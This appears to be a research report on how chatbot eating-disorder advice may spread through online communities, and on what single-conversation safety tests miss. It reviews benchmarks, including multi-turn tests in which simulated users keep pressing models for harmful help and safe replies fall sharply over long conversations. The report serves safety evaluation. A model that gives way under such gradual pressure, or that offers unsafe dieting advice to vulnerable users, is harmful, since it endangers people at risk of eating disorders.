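# Evaluating population-level harms that single-conversation safety testing cannot see

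## What a single-conversation test measures and what happens outside it

In a chatbot safety evaluation, testers give a language model difficult requests, usually before its release, and count how often its answers could do harm. Developers publish the counts in documents called system cards. Many of these evaluations score a single reply, and some score a whole dialogue. Both are single-conversation tests, meaning that they score the text regardless of what happens to it afterwards.

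People forward screenshots of chatbot answers, copy prompts that worked for somebody else, and argue over whose result is better. If enough of them do so, the group itself may change. A population-level harm is a worsening in the health, behaviour or norms of a group, including members who never used the model. Epidemiologists would look for such a harm by measuring a condition's prevalence (the share of a population that has it at a given time) and its incidence (the rate at which new cases appear), whereas a single-conversation test measures the failure rate on test prompts.

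### From prompt to failure rate

The test starts from a prompt set, a list of messages that testers have written or collected. In the simplest form, the model gets one message with no earlier conversation or context. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used this form for suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with a parallel set of harmless questions to catch needless refusals.

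Anthropic then has the model answer twice, once without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), as a programmer would access it, and once with the system prompt used on the company's consumer site. Neither run includes the live product's other safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, so the score describes the model but not exactly the service that people use.

Next, a grader compares each answer with a rubric, the written rules for what counts as harmful. The grader is often a second language model. OpenAI described such grading models in an addendum to the system card for its GPT-5 model. They check whether an answer contains anything OpenAI's policies disallow.

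Anthropic reports the verdicts as the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the failure rate, which for disordered eating is about 4.3% for the bare model and 0.6% on the consumer site.

Such a figure is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the denominator, the number of people, conversations or views among which harms are counted. Here the denominator is a list of prompts that testers chose for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic, because the company built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly. A model that fails on 4% of such prompts could fail far less often in ordinary use.

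A yes-or-no verdict also discards information. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, used human labels to place prompts and responses on a four-level severity scale. They found that 61% of responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful. In some of the cases where the response was more harmful, the prompt was benign and the model added unrequested harmful detail.

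Tests of longer dialogues keep the same parts and add a simulated user. Anthropic's policy experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the role over many turns. A conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. These tests cover much more of what one person might go through, but they still don't score anything that happens after the dialogue ends.

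### Pro-eating-disorder communities

A pro-eating-disorder community is an online group whose members encourage disordered eating or treat it as a way of life. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes members exchanging advice on losing weight and hiding the loss, as well as thinspiration, which is images or text meant to motivate extreme thinness. Members also offer one another sympathy, a place to vent and information about the illness. Some compete to lose weight or ask the group to hold them to a goal.

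Most people do not join online eating disorder communities to become more ill. *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content* (Khatwa, Rees and colleagues, 2026) brought together 13 interview-based and similar studies of people aged 11 to 25 who had lived with an eating disorder or disordered eating. In 11 of the studies, participants spoke of isolation, loneliness or being misunderstood offline. Anonymity made it easier to talk online, and participants valued the company even though they knew it could hurt them. They also went to these spaces to learn from more experienced users, and some saw part of what they learned as a way to limit the damage. Others had arrived while looking for healthier recipes or general weight-loss material, which people now also ask chatbots about.

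These groups are useful to an evaluator because peer influence usually leaves no record. *Estimating Determinants of Attrition in Eating Disorder Communities on Twitter* notes that relatively anonymous communities produce a large written record of concerns, emotions and social interactions. Reposts also show who passes on whose words. This record is especially valuable for eating disorders because many sufferers conceal their symptoms out of shame and never seek treatment, according to *Social interactions in online eating disorder communities*. Researchers can also compare communities that take opposite stances on the same illness, although their content can overlap. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) found pro-eating-disorder elements in half of 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags.

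The case also has weaknesses. Similar people tend to connect (homophily), which can look like influence. If everyone in a group diets strictly, the members may have influenced one another, or they may have met because they were already dieting that way. Also, none of the 13 studies that Khatwa and colleagues reviewed was about chatbots. The communities provide evidence of what peers do with advice, but not of whether they treat a chatbot's advice the same way.

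### A diet answer that travels

Suppose a student, Leah, asks a chatbot for help losing weight quickly. It offers a restrained plan, warns against going too far and suggests seeing a doctor. A grader would pass this reply. Leah posts a screenshot to an online group whose members already talk a lot about food and weight. Several of them copy her prompt into their own chatbots, adjust the wording and post the replies, and they begin comparing whose plan is strictest. Other members never open a chatbot but read the thread every evening. After some weeks, strict dieting seems ordinary to most of the group.

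A single-conversation test covers one point in this chain, the chatbot's reply to Leah, or strictly, its reply to a test prompt that resembles hers. Testers could also score the replies to the copied prompts individually, and might pass every one. These tests don't cover the screenshot, the comparison or the change in what the group regards as ordinary.

The grader may not have made a mistake. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put health and finance questions to three leading models of the time. Another model rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards. When the grader had no information about the user, answers scored about 5, or "safe". When it also had the profile of a highly vulnerable person, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".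 Including as many as five facts about the user in the prompt did not fully close the gap. The team did not check its grader against human raters on any scale, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. The direction is what matters for Leah's group, because a grader without context rates answers as if for an average user, and the people reading that thread are probably more vulnerable than average.

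Four terms describe what happens in the group. Direct exposure means receiving a model output in one's own conversation, as Leah and the members who copied her prompt did. Indirect exposure means meeting a model output, or its influence, through other people. The evening readers have only indirect exposure, while Leah has both kinds once she reads the plans that others post. Amplification is an increase in the number of people a piece of content reaches, through reposting or recommendation. Leah's screenshot is a small example. A platform that favours busy threads can produce a larger one, because recommendation systems select posts by predicted engagement, as Griffiths and colleagues explain. Normalisation is the process by which a group comes to see a behaviour as common or acceptable. The group can come to see strict dieting this way because everyone seems to be doing it, even if nobody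 recommends it.

The nearest published scheme comes from Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), who borrow from research on air pollution in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*. They separate personal exposure, the deliberate use of an AI tool, from ambient exposure, which reaches people whether or not they choose to use one. Ambient exposure is broader than indirect exposure because it includes an insurer's algorithm or a hospital's triage software as well as the influence of friends. In a US survey they cite, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, so roughly two in five did not. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) gives a harmless example of how a model's output may spread beyond its users. It examines AI-associated wording in unscripted spoken English and argues that the recent change may not come solely from people using the models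 as tools. The paper describes it as only plausible that words are spreading from speaker to speaker.

Groups also select which replies spread. Suppose that one reply in a hundred to Leah's prompt is dangerously strict, and that 50 members each try it. If the replies vary independently, the chance that at least one member gets a dangerous reply is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If members prize strictness, that reply is the most likely to reach everyone by the evening, even though the test's 1% failure rate was accurate.

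Leah's story is invented, and any link in it could be weak. Burton's article *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, about a study of diet plans that chatbots wrote for teenagers, quotes the public-health researcher Rebecca Raeside, who says her young participants often combine chatbot answers with other information. A teenager who gets a bad plan may therefore not follow it. Bilen, speaking for the study, agrees that researchers still need to find out how people use such plans in real life and whether the plans change how they eat.

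### Three kinds of harm that are easy to confuse

Some harm builds up over one person's long conversation. Leah might talk to the chatbot until three in the morning, with each reply giving slightly worse advice than the last. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated users to look for this pattern in mental-health conversations, and argues that filters that check one response at a time largely miss it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) similarly criticizes existing tests and includes anorexia among the harms it simulates. The problem is serious, but a longer single-conversation test can in principle catch it.

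Separate harms to individuals can also add up to a large total. If one conversation in 10,000 leaves somebody worse off, and 20 million people have one conversation each, then 2,000 people are harmed. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* also argues that a modest risk per conversation matters when millions of people bring their emotional troubles to chatbots. Calculating the total requires a failure rate, a count of real conversations and an estimate of how often a bad answer leads to injury.

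From here on, this report is mainly about a different kind of harm, which passes between people. If no user ever mentioned a chatbot, or anything learned from one, to anybody else, Leah's long night would go just as badly and the 2,000 would still come to harm, but the evening readers would be unaffected.

The sum of separate harms still matters for measurement because it is the baseline for detecting any effect between people. Let Y(a, g) be the severity of a member's disordered eating some months later, where a is 1 if the member had a conversation of the relevant kind and 0 if not, and g is the share of the other members who had one. The sum of separate harms is the difference Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), the effect on a user whose companions had no such conversation, added up over all users. The effect on an evening reader is Y(0, g) − Y(0, 0). This is a spillover, also called interference, in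 which one person's exposure affects another person's outcome. If a survey finds more disordered eating in Leah's group, the increase combines both effects, and an evaluator who cannot estimate the separate harms will not know how much of it to attribute to spillover.

Standard methods assume that the second term is zero. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI breaks this assumption, because one person's use can change what that person's peers encounter. The resulting error can make a chatbot look safer than it is. An experimenter might give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of Leah's group and compare the two halves some weeks later. Because both halves read the same thread, both might get worse, and the comparison would show little difference. Cluster randomisation avoids much of this problem by assigning whole groups, not individuals, to each condition.

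## Checking what current eating-disorder tests of chatbots cover

To distinguish spillover from direct harm, an evaluator first needs to know how a chatbot responds to its users. Several research teams have tested this for eating disorders, looking for much more than openly dangerous advice. They vary the question, the apparent user or the length of the conversation, then score the model's replies. None of them tracks how a second person interprets the replies.

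### What should count as a harmful answer

A test can only find the kinds of harm that its rubric covers, and some rubrics have been narrow. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) points out that the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, limited its eating-disorder category to content that encourages or enables intentional self-harm. The benchmark explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors. Many other schemes put eating disorders under a general self-harm heading, which makes it hard to see how a model does on eating disorders alone.

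To find out what a better rubric should contain, the two authors interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates with expertise in eating disorders, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They sorted the experts' concerns into seven categories of risk:

- generalised guidance on diet and health
- encouragement of disordered behaviours
- help with concealing symptoms
- thinspiration, in images or in text
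- reinforcement of negative self-beliefs and comparisons
- excessive focus on the body
- narrow or biased views of who develops an eating disorder

Generalised guidance is the category that differs most from what ordinary safety testing looks for, because the text may contain nothing that looks wrong. A reply can follow official guidelines and still be what the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft called "just wrong for this population". Brittany Matheson, another of the experts, gave the example of a doughnut for breakfast, which may be a bad idea for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Clinicians use tone, history and body language to tell such cases apart, while a chatbot usually has only the words. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm, so anyone writing a rubric for this category has to take a position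 on that question.

Parts of the list already concern people other than the user. Winecoff and Klyman note that users may want thinspiration for others as well as themselves, and that pro-eating-disorder communities have begun to use AI tools, citing a 2023 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate among other sources. Clinicians also told them that they sometimes avoid group therapy, particularly for adolescents, because patients may start competing over who is sickest. Winecoff and Klyman think a chatbot does not provoke this rivalry the way people do. That seems right for a private conversation, but the members of Leah's group post their plans in a thread and compare them, so the same rivalry can arise there.

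Winecoff and Klyman interviewed professionals rather than people with lived experience of eating disorders, partly because discussing triggering exchanges could itself do harm. The interviews produced a list of things to look for, but no estimate of how often any of them happens. Winecoff and Klyman did not test models systematically and left it to others to turn the list into a measurement.

### The same question from different people

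Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, built a scored test on the seven categories. They used a language model to find requests for advice among posts on an online eating disorder forum, drew 100 of them at random and dropped the very short ones, which left 97 questions. Such prompts are harder to handle than openly harmful requests because the writers often present their aims as ordinary questions about food or weight, and any sign of illness may be in the group's jargon.

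The team then varied who seemed to be asking. They attached short first-person profiles, written like social media bios, that each disclosed two of three attributes: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (female or male) and body mass index, or BMI (low or high). All possible pairings make 16 profiles. Each model received each of the 97 questions once with every profile and once without a profile, for a total of 97 × 17 = 1,649 combinations. The three models, recent versions of Gemma, GLM and Qwen, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

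A Claude model graded each reply in all seven categories. It gave 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high, and the safety score is the total as a share of the maximum:

Safety score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) / (7 × 2)

The grader labelled flat refusals separately, but these made up only 0.04% of responses.

An average of this kind treats one serious failure the same as two milder ones. A reply with low risk in six categories and high risk in the seventh scores 12/14, or 86%, and so does a reply with low risk in five categories and medium risk in two. That may be acceptable for ranking models, but if a group passes round the strictest reply it receives, an evaluator needs to know how many replies were high-risk. Wang and colleagues also report this, and found that high-risk responses were about twice as common when the model had no profile.

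Adding any profile raised the mean score by six to eight points, and adding one that disclosed an eating disorder raised it by 10 to 14. The grader also received the profile, with instructions to treat advice as riskier when the user showed signs of vulnerability. Because of this tougher standard, the score increases may understate how much the replies improved. The models can evidently give careful replies, but they often fail to identify a vulnerable user from the question alone.

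Disclosure did not improve scores in every category. They fell in the category for narrow views of eating disorders, where models gave more cautious advice but often left the user's misconceptions uncorrected, such as those about who can be ill or what counts as a real illness. Without a profile, the models did best at refusing to help conceal symptoms. They scored worst in the categories for general advice and for encouraging disordered behaviours, where a harmful reply can look like a normal health tip.

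Body size made the largest difference. For the same question, replies to users with a high BMI scored about 15 points lower than replies to users with a low BMI on Gemma and GLM, and 25 points lower on Qwen. Gaps by race and gender were generally under five points, with safer replies for women and for White users. The authors interpret this pattern as reflecting the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women. That interpretation is reasonable, but each BMI profile also stated a goal BMI, so some of the BMI gap may reflect the user's goal.

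The gap matters more when people share replies, which the experiment did not test. A model adjusts its answer to the person who asks, so a shared screenshot can reach people the answer was not meant for. If a member of Leah's group with a high BMI posts a plan with few safeguards, a member with a low BMI reads advice that the model might have handled much more carefully had she asked herself.

The reliability of the scores depends on the automated grader. One clinician rated replies to 30 of the questions and chose the same label as the grader in 74% of cases. The grader rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%, so the absolute scores probably make the models look safer than they are. The clinician saw only replies to questions without a profile, so nobody checked the grader on the comparisons between profiles. If the grader is biased by the same stereotype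 about thinness, it would have underrated the risk of advice to larger people, and the true gap would be wider than 15 to 25 points.

### The same person with a different request

Real posts mix many features, so it is hard to tell which one caused a bad reply. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) gave up realism to separate these features. They built 11,712 prompts, each combining a context (what the user reveals about the situation) with a request (what the user wants), and either part could be neutral or risky. A risky context disclosed an eating disorder or gave a misleading account of who was asking, and a risky request was for something like a highly restrictive meal plan.

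They tested the prompts on three small open-weight models from 2024. They used simple keyword rules to sort the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and no refusal. One of the authors, a clinician, judged the safety of 268 replies. The table shows how many of the replies that gave advice the clinician judged unsafe.

| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 4.3% | 31.8% | 30.4% |
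| Neutral | Risky | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Risky | Neutral | 91.3% | no advice given | 66.7% |
| Risky | Risky | 68.2% | 0% | 90.0% |

The 68.2% rate of unsafe replies in risky contexts given in the paper's summary is for Qwen alone. Rates for the other combinations of model and condition range from zero to above 90%. Each combination had only 21 to 23 replies, and the percentages exclude full refusals, all of which the clinician judged safe. A few different verdicts would therefore change any of these percentages considerably.

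The second row of the table, in which the user asks for something restrictive and discloses nothing, matters most for groups. Across the full prompt set, the models complied without any refusal or warning 84% to 100% of the time. People who copy a prompt from a thread are likely to send this kind of message, because they copy the request and not the poster's medical history. When Leah's companions paste her prompt into their own chatbots, they may leave out the disclosure that would have led the model to respond more cautiously.

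The keyword rules classed about 70% of Qwen's replies to doubly risky prompts as full refusals, yet none of the 22 that the clinician reviewed was a full refusal. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the rules mislabelled many replies or the reviewed sample was unrepresentative. Until that is settled, the broad pattern is safer to use than the individual rates.

Pucci and colleagues also counted words that might encourage "food noise", a clinical term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. These included the language of restriction and diet culture. Nearly every reply that complied with a request contained some, especially when the prompt was neutral. The count comes closer than the safety verdicts to detecting language that could normalise restriction, since a reply can treat restriction as ordinary without giving a dangerous instruction. But it is imprecise,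 because its word lists include common foods and cooking methods, which a reply about dinner can hardly avoid.

Peers in online eating disorder communities also give advice, so an evaluator would want to know how a chatbot's reply differs from the advice they would have given anyway. *Generative AI for eating disorders* (2026), by Yim, Yoo and colleagues, compared AI replies with human ones from these communities. According to Wang and colleagues, the study found systematic differences in wordiness, politeness, empathy and variety of meaning, and a clinical review found that some AI replies reinforced disordered behaviours or gave overgeneralised health advice. Such a comparison can show that the two kinds of text differ, but not whether people believe, follow or repost one more than the other.

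### Letting the conversation run

People often reveal signs of vulnerability gradually, which a single message cannot reproduce. Clinicians designed the MPACT-ED benchmark to address this. According to Wang and colleagues, it contains multi-turn conversations that cover mild symptoms, explicit disordered eating and highly vulnerable users. Human evaluators judge whether the model detects the risk, interprets its severity correctly and responds with suitable guidance. The company behind it, mpathic, gives more weight to the higher-risk scenarios.

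mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that every model tested did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk and missed subtle but important cues. The technology news site GeekWire attributes the difficulty to eating disorder risk being masked by culturally normal talk of dieting, discipline or health. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour. GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behaviour but was also the most likely to provide harmful or risky information, so a supportive manner evidently did not ensure that the content was safe.

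Trained clinicians scored the replies in MPACT-ED, so it avoids the lenient automated grading that weakens the test by Wang and colleagues. However, mpathic discloses that it works for several of the laboratories whose models it may test. The results also date quickly, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) adds that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes the model's overall quality hard to track.

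Clinicians' time limits how many conversations such a benchmark can hold, but simulation removes that limit. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, in which a language model plays the user. Its 30 simulated users combine each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky or wanting to hear that symptoms are harmless. Each user talked three times to each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. A grading model scored every exchange on 13 kinds of mental-health risk.

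The title refers to a process in which seemingly helpful replies feed an illness. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether something is contaminated, and the chatbot offers reassurance. This brings brief relief, so the person asks again, and the habit of checking grows stronger. This can happen without any single reply breaking a rule.

Concerning behaviour tended to increase as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Risk stayed low throughout some conversations and rose sharply after the first exchange in others. In still others it climbed slowly, or rose and then fell back. A tester who scored only the opening reply could not have told a slow climb from a conversation that stayed safe. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. The scores look fairly dependable, since those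 from two different grading models were closely correlated (0.9). The grader also almost perfectly separated sample conversations of known high and low risk, though intermediate cases are presumably harder to grade.

None of SIM-VAIL's five vulnerabilities is an eating disorder, so it supports the case for longer tests but doesn't measure how much conversation length matters for eating disorders. Two of its six aims, playing down symptoms and glorifying extreme states, would apply to eating disorders with little change.

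Ten exchanges is still short for someone who talks to a chatbot every night. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models in much longer conversations, with a second copy of each model playing a user who kept pressing for harmful help. The first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the topic. That share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first.

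These figures give the share of replies that were safe at a given point in the conversation. The test was hard because the simulated user kept pushing for unsafe replies, which most vulnerable users do not set out to do. Salmani and Lewis used only two opening prompts, one on specialised medical advice and one on weapons, and relied on one automated classifier without human review. The model's replies kept getting worse even as the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful, which should worry anyone testing ordinary conversations. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions make later ones more likely because they stay in the conversation history, but they also warn that an innocuous-looking message can still serve a harmful goal.

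A model playing a simulated user may not stay in character. In a pilot by Wang and colleagues, simulated users steered the conversations away from the original questions, and the team went back to single replies. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulated patients stay stable over many turns. If a simulated patient drifts towards cheerful compliance, a long test will consist of conversations that real patients do not have.

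### From what the model writes to what people do

Tests that use longer conversations still examine only transcripts. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Every reply passes a standard safety test, yet the student's decisions and emotional attachments gradually change for the worse. The paper identifies three faults in tests that would miss this. Most of them score single exchanges, and they assume one universal user. They also lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure what they are supposed to measure, the effect on a person.

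The newer tests have made fair progress on the first two faults. MPACT-ED and SIM-VAIL follow conversations, and Wang and colleagues vary the user. All of them still have the third fault. A grader who marks a reply as encouraging restriction is predicting that someone will restrict more, and no test described so far checks whether that happens.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that evaluators design scenarios around what users want and how they interact with the system. Evaluators should then write down how they think a property of the model affects its replies and how those replies change the person, and measure the change in the person. In Leah's case, this would mean asking what she now believes about normal eating and how she eats some weeks later. The evidence could come from controlled studies with volunteers, real chat logs, or simulated users whose behaviour researchers have checked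 against real people. Each source has drawbacks. Controlled studies expose volunteers to a suspected harm, while developers hold the best logs and have privacy reasons not to share them.

A small amount of such work exists for eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman describe a ten-day field study in which participants used a chatbot designed to help them manage an eating disorder. Participants valued having somewhere to talk without judgement and trusted the chatbot highly, but it sometimes echoed or strengthened unhealthy ways of thinking. A transcript test could have found those replies, but it would have missed how much participants trusted the chatbot, which affects how much harm the replies can do.

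Ibrahim and colleagues' scheme for interactive evaluation includes cases where someone unintentionally harms another person by using a model, such as a manager who trusts a biased recommendation and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. Leah's screenshot would fit there. But the outcomes they propose to measure are the user's feelings, beliefs and actions, and the quality of what the user and model produce together, so their measures would miss the effects on the evening readers. They acknowledge that controlled studies may capture effects on individuals and still miss "broader systemic patterns".

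*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) presents a wider framework that covers those patterns and divides safety evaluation into three layers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) briefly defines each. Capability evaluation examines the system's outputs and components in isolation, and can give early warning of harm but not sufficient evidence of it. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system. Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment, including effects that emerge only at scale.

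By these definitions, a test with a simulated user belongs to the capability layer, however long the conversation lasts, because no real person has used the chatbot. The change in Leah's group belongs to the systemic impact layer, although the usual examples of that layer, such as political polarisation or falling trust in public media, are far larger than a forum thread. An evaluator who looks for systemic impact only in whole countries could overlook a group of 50 people.

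Google DeepMind (2023) found that 85.6% of the safety evaluations then available concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. That survey is three years old and covers all kinds of harm, so it doesn't show the current proportions for eating-disorder tests. Still, recent eating-disorder tests have mostly improved capability evaluation by using more realistic questions and longer conversations.

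*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" to describe how the parts of an AI system affect one another. These parts include the model, its instructions, its filters and any databases it draws on. The term does not refer to people copying or persuading one another. In the paper's example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a moment of stress results in a formal report.

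Their argument is still relevant to how widely a test result applies, because people use a model through a particular product. For example, the US National Eating Disorders Association offered a support chatbot called Tessa, which was designed to give a limited set of prewritten replies. According to the association, as Winecoff and Klyman report, the technology supplier replaced these with a generative model without telling it. Tessa began giving weight-loss advice, and the association shut it down. Even an accurate test of the original version would not have shown how the new one behaved.

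### How far each test reaches

Developers have good reasons to keep testing replies. They can run these tests on an unreleased model without putting a vulnerable person at risk, and repeat them after every update. By the time a study that follows users for months ends, the model it examined may have been retired. Matched prompts can also isolate a cause, such as a stated body size, that would be hard to separate from everything else in a real person's life. Direct exposure comes first in any chain like Leah's, so it is easier to prevent a dangerous reply before release than to trace it through a thread afterward.

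Such tests could also become more informative without becoming more expensive. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once experiments with people have tied a pattern in a model's replies to a real effect, testers can look for that pattern with a quick automated test. For eating disorders, researchers would first have to run those experiments. For the pattern to be evidence of effects on groups, the experiments would also have to measure effects on people other than the user. The table compares the tests by what each one measures.

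| Test | Response | Conversation | User outcome | Other people's outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, in seven risk categories | No | No | No |
| Pucci and colleagues | Yes, by refusal, vocabulary and clinician's verdict | No | No | No |
| MPACT-ED, from mpathic | Yes, scored by clinicians | Yes, several turns | No | No |
| SIM-VAIL, from Weilnhammer and colleagues | Yes, on 13 kinds of risk | Yes, up to 10 exchanges | No, simulated users | No |
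| Salmani and Lewis | Yes, as safe or unsafe | Yes, up to 51 replies | No, simulated users | No |
| Interactive evaluation, as proposed by Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, when real people take part | Named as a type of harm, with no measure proposed |

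## How advice spreads and becomes normal in pro-eating-disorder communities

None of these tests measures what happens after someone shares a reply with a group. Researchers have traced what members of pro-eating-disorder communities pass to one another, though mostly in data from before chatbots were common. An evaluator can use their work to break the story of Leah's group into steps. People find the group, are welcomed, learn its language, compare their progress, repost one another's material and lose contact with anyone who favours recovery. No study has followed the same members through all these steps, so the order is only a convenient way to arrange the evidence.

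### Finding the group

People can reach these communities through ordinary dieting topics. In *Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Lerman, Karnati and colleagues (2023) collected about 2.5 million tweets from October 2022 to March 2023 and mapped their hashtags, linking any two that appeared together in at least 100 tweets. Hashtags that promote eating disorders formed a tight cluster with strong links to the mainstream topics of diet, weight loss, fasting and mental health. Someone reading dieting advice could therefore reach the cluster by clicking a single hashtag.

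The map shows which labels authors combined, but not whether any reader moved from one label to another. Recommendation systems may also lead people to this material, but a collection of posts doesn't record what those systems showed to whom. Platforms also handled searches differently. In 2023, TikTok sent people who searched for it to mental-health resources, while Twitter (now X) returned the posts. To learn how people arrive, an evaluator would need the platforms' records of searches, recommendations and views.

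Members of pro-eating-disorder groups may discourage newcomers rather than recruit them. The sociologists Natalie Boero and C.J. Pascoe studied 14 groups on the social network MySpace in 2005 and 2006, with 3,354 participants and 2,156 discussion threads. *Individual & social 'embodiment' online* (Collier, 2012) reports that they found members tried to limit the number of newcomers and mocked people they considered mere dieters. Such a group can still be easy to find, and the people it turns away may keep reading its discussions.

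### Welcome and support

On Twitter, newcomers often introduce themselves and ask others to follow them. Lerman and colleagues (2023) counted 128,381 tweets with hashtags for finding mutual followers and 1,803 with hashtags for finding a dieting partner or coach. The tweets seeking a dieting partner or coach received more replies on average (1.07 compared with 0.70).

Replies in these communities are often kind. Lerman and colleagues' later comparison of Twitter, TikTok and Reddit used language models to label the emotions in posts. Opening posts in eating-disorder communities on Twitter and Reddit contained more negative emotion than those elsewhere, and the replies contained more joy and love, as one would expect if people vent and others comfort them. The same pattern appeared in Reddit's mental-health forums and in a Twitter community that criticises pro-eating-disorder content, so it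 does not distinguish harmful groups from helpful ones.

*Tied In on TikTok* (Bickham, Chu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43,040 videos about eating disorders and more than 560,000 comments, and counted how many comments each pair of users had exchanged. Under recovery videos, pairs who had exchanged 20 or more comments were much more positive in tone than pairs who had exchanged one. Under pro-eating-disorder videos, tone hardly changed with repeated contact, and regular correspondents mostly traded information and compared bodies. The pro-eating-disorder result is weaker because it comes from only 1,247 videos, and about a third of the videos with that label in a hand-checked sample were mislabelled. It is still a reason not to use warmth as a sign that advice is passing between people.

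The support that members give one another is a benefit in its own right. *Sociability and support in online eating disorder communities* surveyed users of French- and English-language sites of this kind in 2011–12 and concluded that the sites may provide mutual help, advice and emotional support that ultimately benefit health. A short article with nearly the same title, which summarises a larger research project, goes further. It describes the sites as an imperfect complement to health services, and their users as people who want extra support and do not reject ordinary health norms. Chung, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Adolescent Peer Influence on Eating Behaviors via Social Media*, found only six studies that met their criteria. One was about a British youth forum with 119 usernames, whose members offered one another friendship, mentoring and help avoiding relapse.

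These sources show that people seek and receive support, but not that their eating improved as a result. Even so, an evaluation that counts only harmful posts will mislead, because closing a group would count as pure gain even if some members lost the only people they could talk to about their illness. Evaluators should report benefits and harms separately, since a single net score can hide that one person was comforted while another became more ill. Support may also be one reason people stay in a group whose advice harms them, so the same friendly reply can both help them and prolong their exposure to that advice.

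### Learning what the group values

Members learn to show that they belong, many by naming the community in their profiles. Lerman and colleagues (2023) found 83,883 accounts that had posted harmful terms and reported that 17% of them identified with the eating-disorder or self-harm community. That percentage is uncertain because it appears to add the totals for the two labels, which would double-count anyone who used both. The paper also gives conflicting totals for the eating-disorder label, 11,126 accounts in one place and 51,060 in another.

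Members of the MySpace groups gained standing by taking part in group weigh-ins, posting photographs and reporting what they had eaten. They could also gain it by demonstrating medical knowledge or describing a hospital stay. A label alone was not enough, and according to Collier's summary, it did not matter whether members had a diagnosis.

*Social interactions in online eating disorder communities*, by Tao Wang, Brede and colleagues (2018), offers a way to measure what a group rewards. The team compared the share of each Twitter user's language that concerned subjects such as body image with the user's PageRank, a score that is high for people who receive many replies and mentions, especially from others who also receive many. People who wrote more about their bodies tended to be more central in the pro-eating-disorder community but more peripheral in the recovery community. Users who expressed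 more negative emotion were peripheral in both.

The team interprets a high score as group approval. This seems reasonable when the replies come from a like-minded community, although a reply can also be a rebuke. The correlation also does not show whether attention encouraged people to write about their bodies or whether people who already did so attracted attention. In either case, newcomers who copy the most visible members will copy those most preoccupied with body image. If Leah's chatbot plan reached such a group, its effect might depend on who posted it, so a monitor should record the poster's position in the group as well as the text.

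### Comparing progress and reposting

Posts about progress give members something to measure themselves against. Lerman and colleagues (2023) sorted the harmful hashtags by purpose. Tweets with the two sets of motivation hashtags, which covered thinspiration and progress pictures, averaged 101 and 132 reposts, but both sets averaged fewer than one reply. Tweets with hashtags for tips were less common, at about 29,000, and averaged roughly 100 reposts.

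About 73% of the tweets in the collection contained harmful terms. Unless the team removed these before drawing the random comparison set, that set consisted largely of the same kind of content, and its average of 140 reposts is weak evidence that harmful content spreads no further than ordinary posts about dieting.

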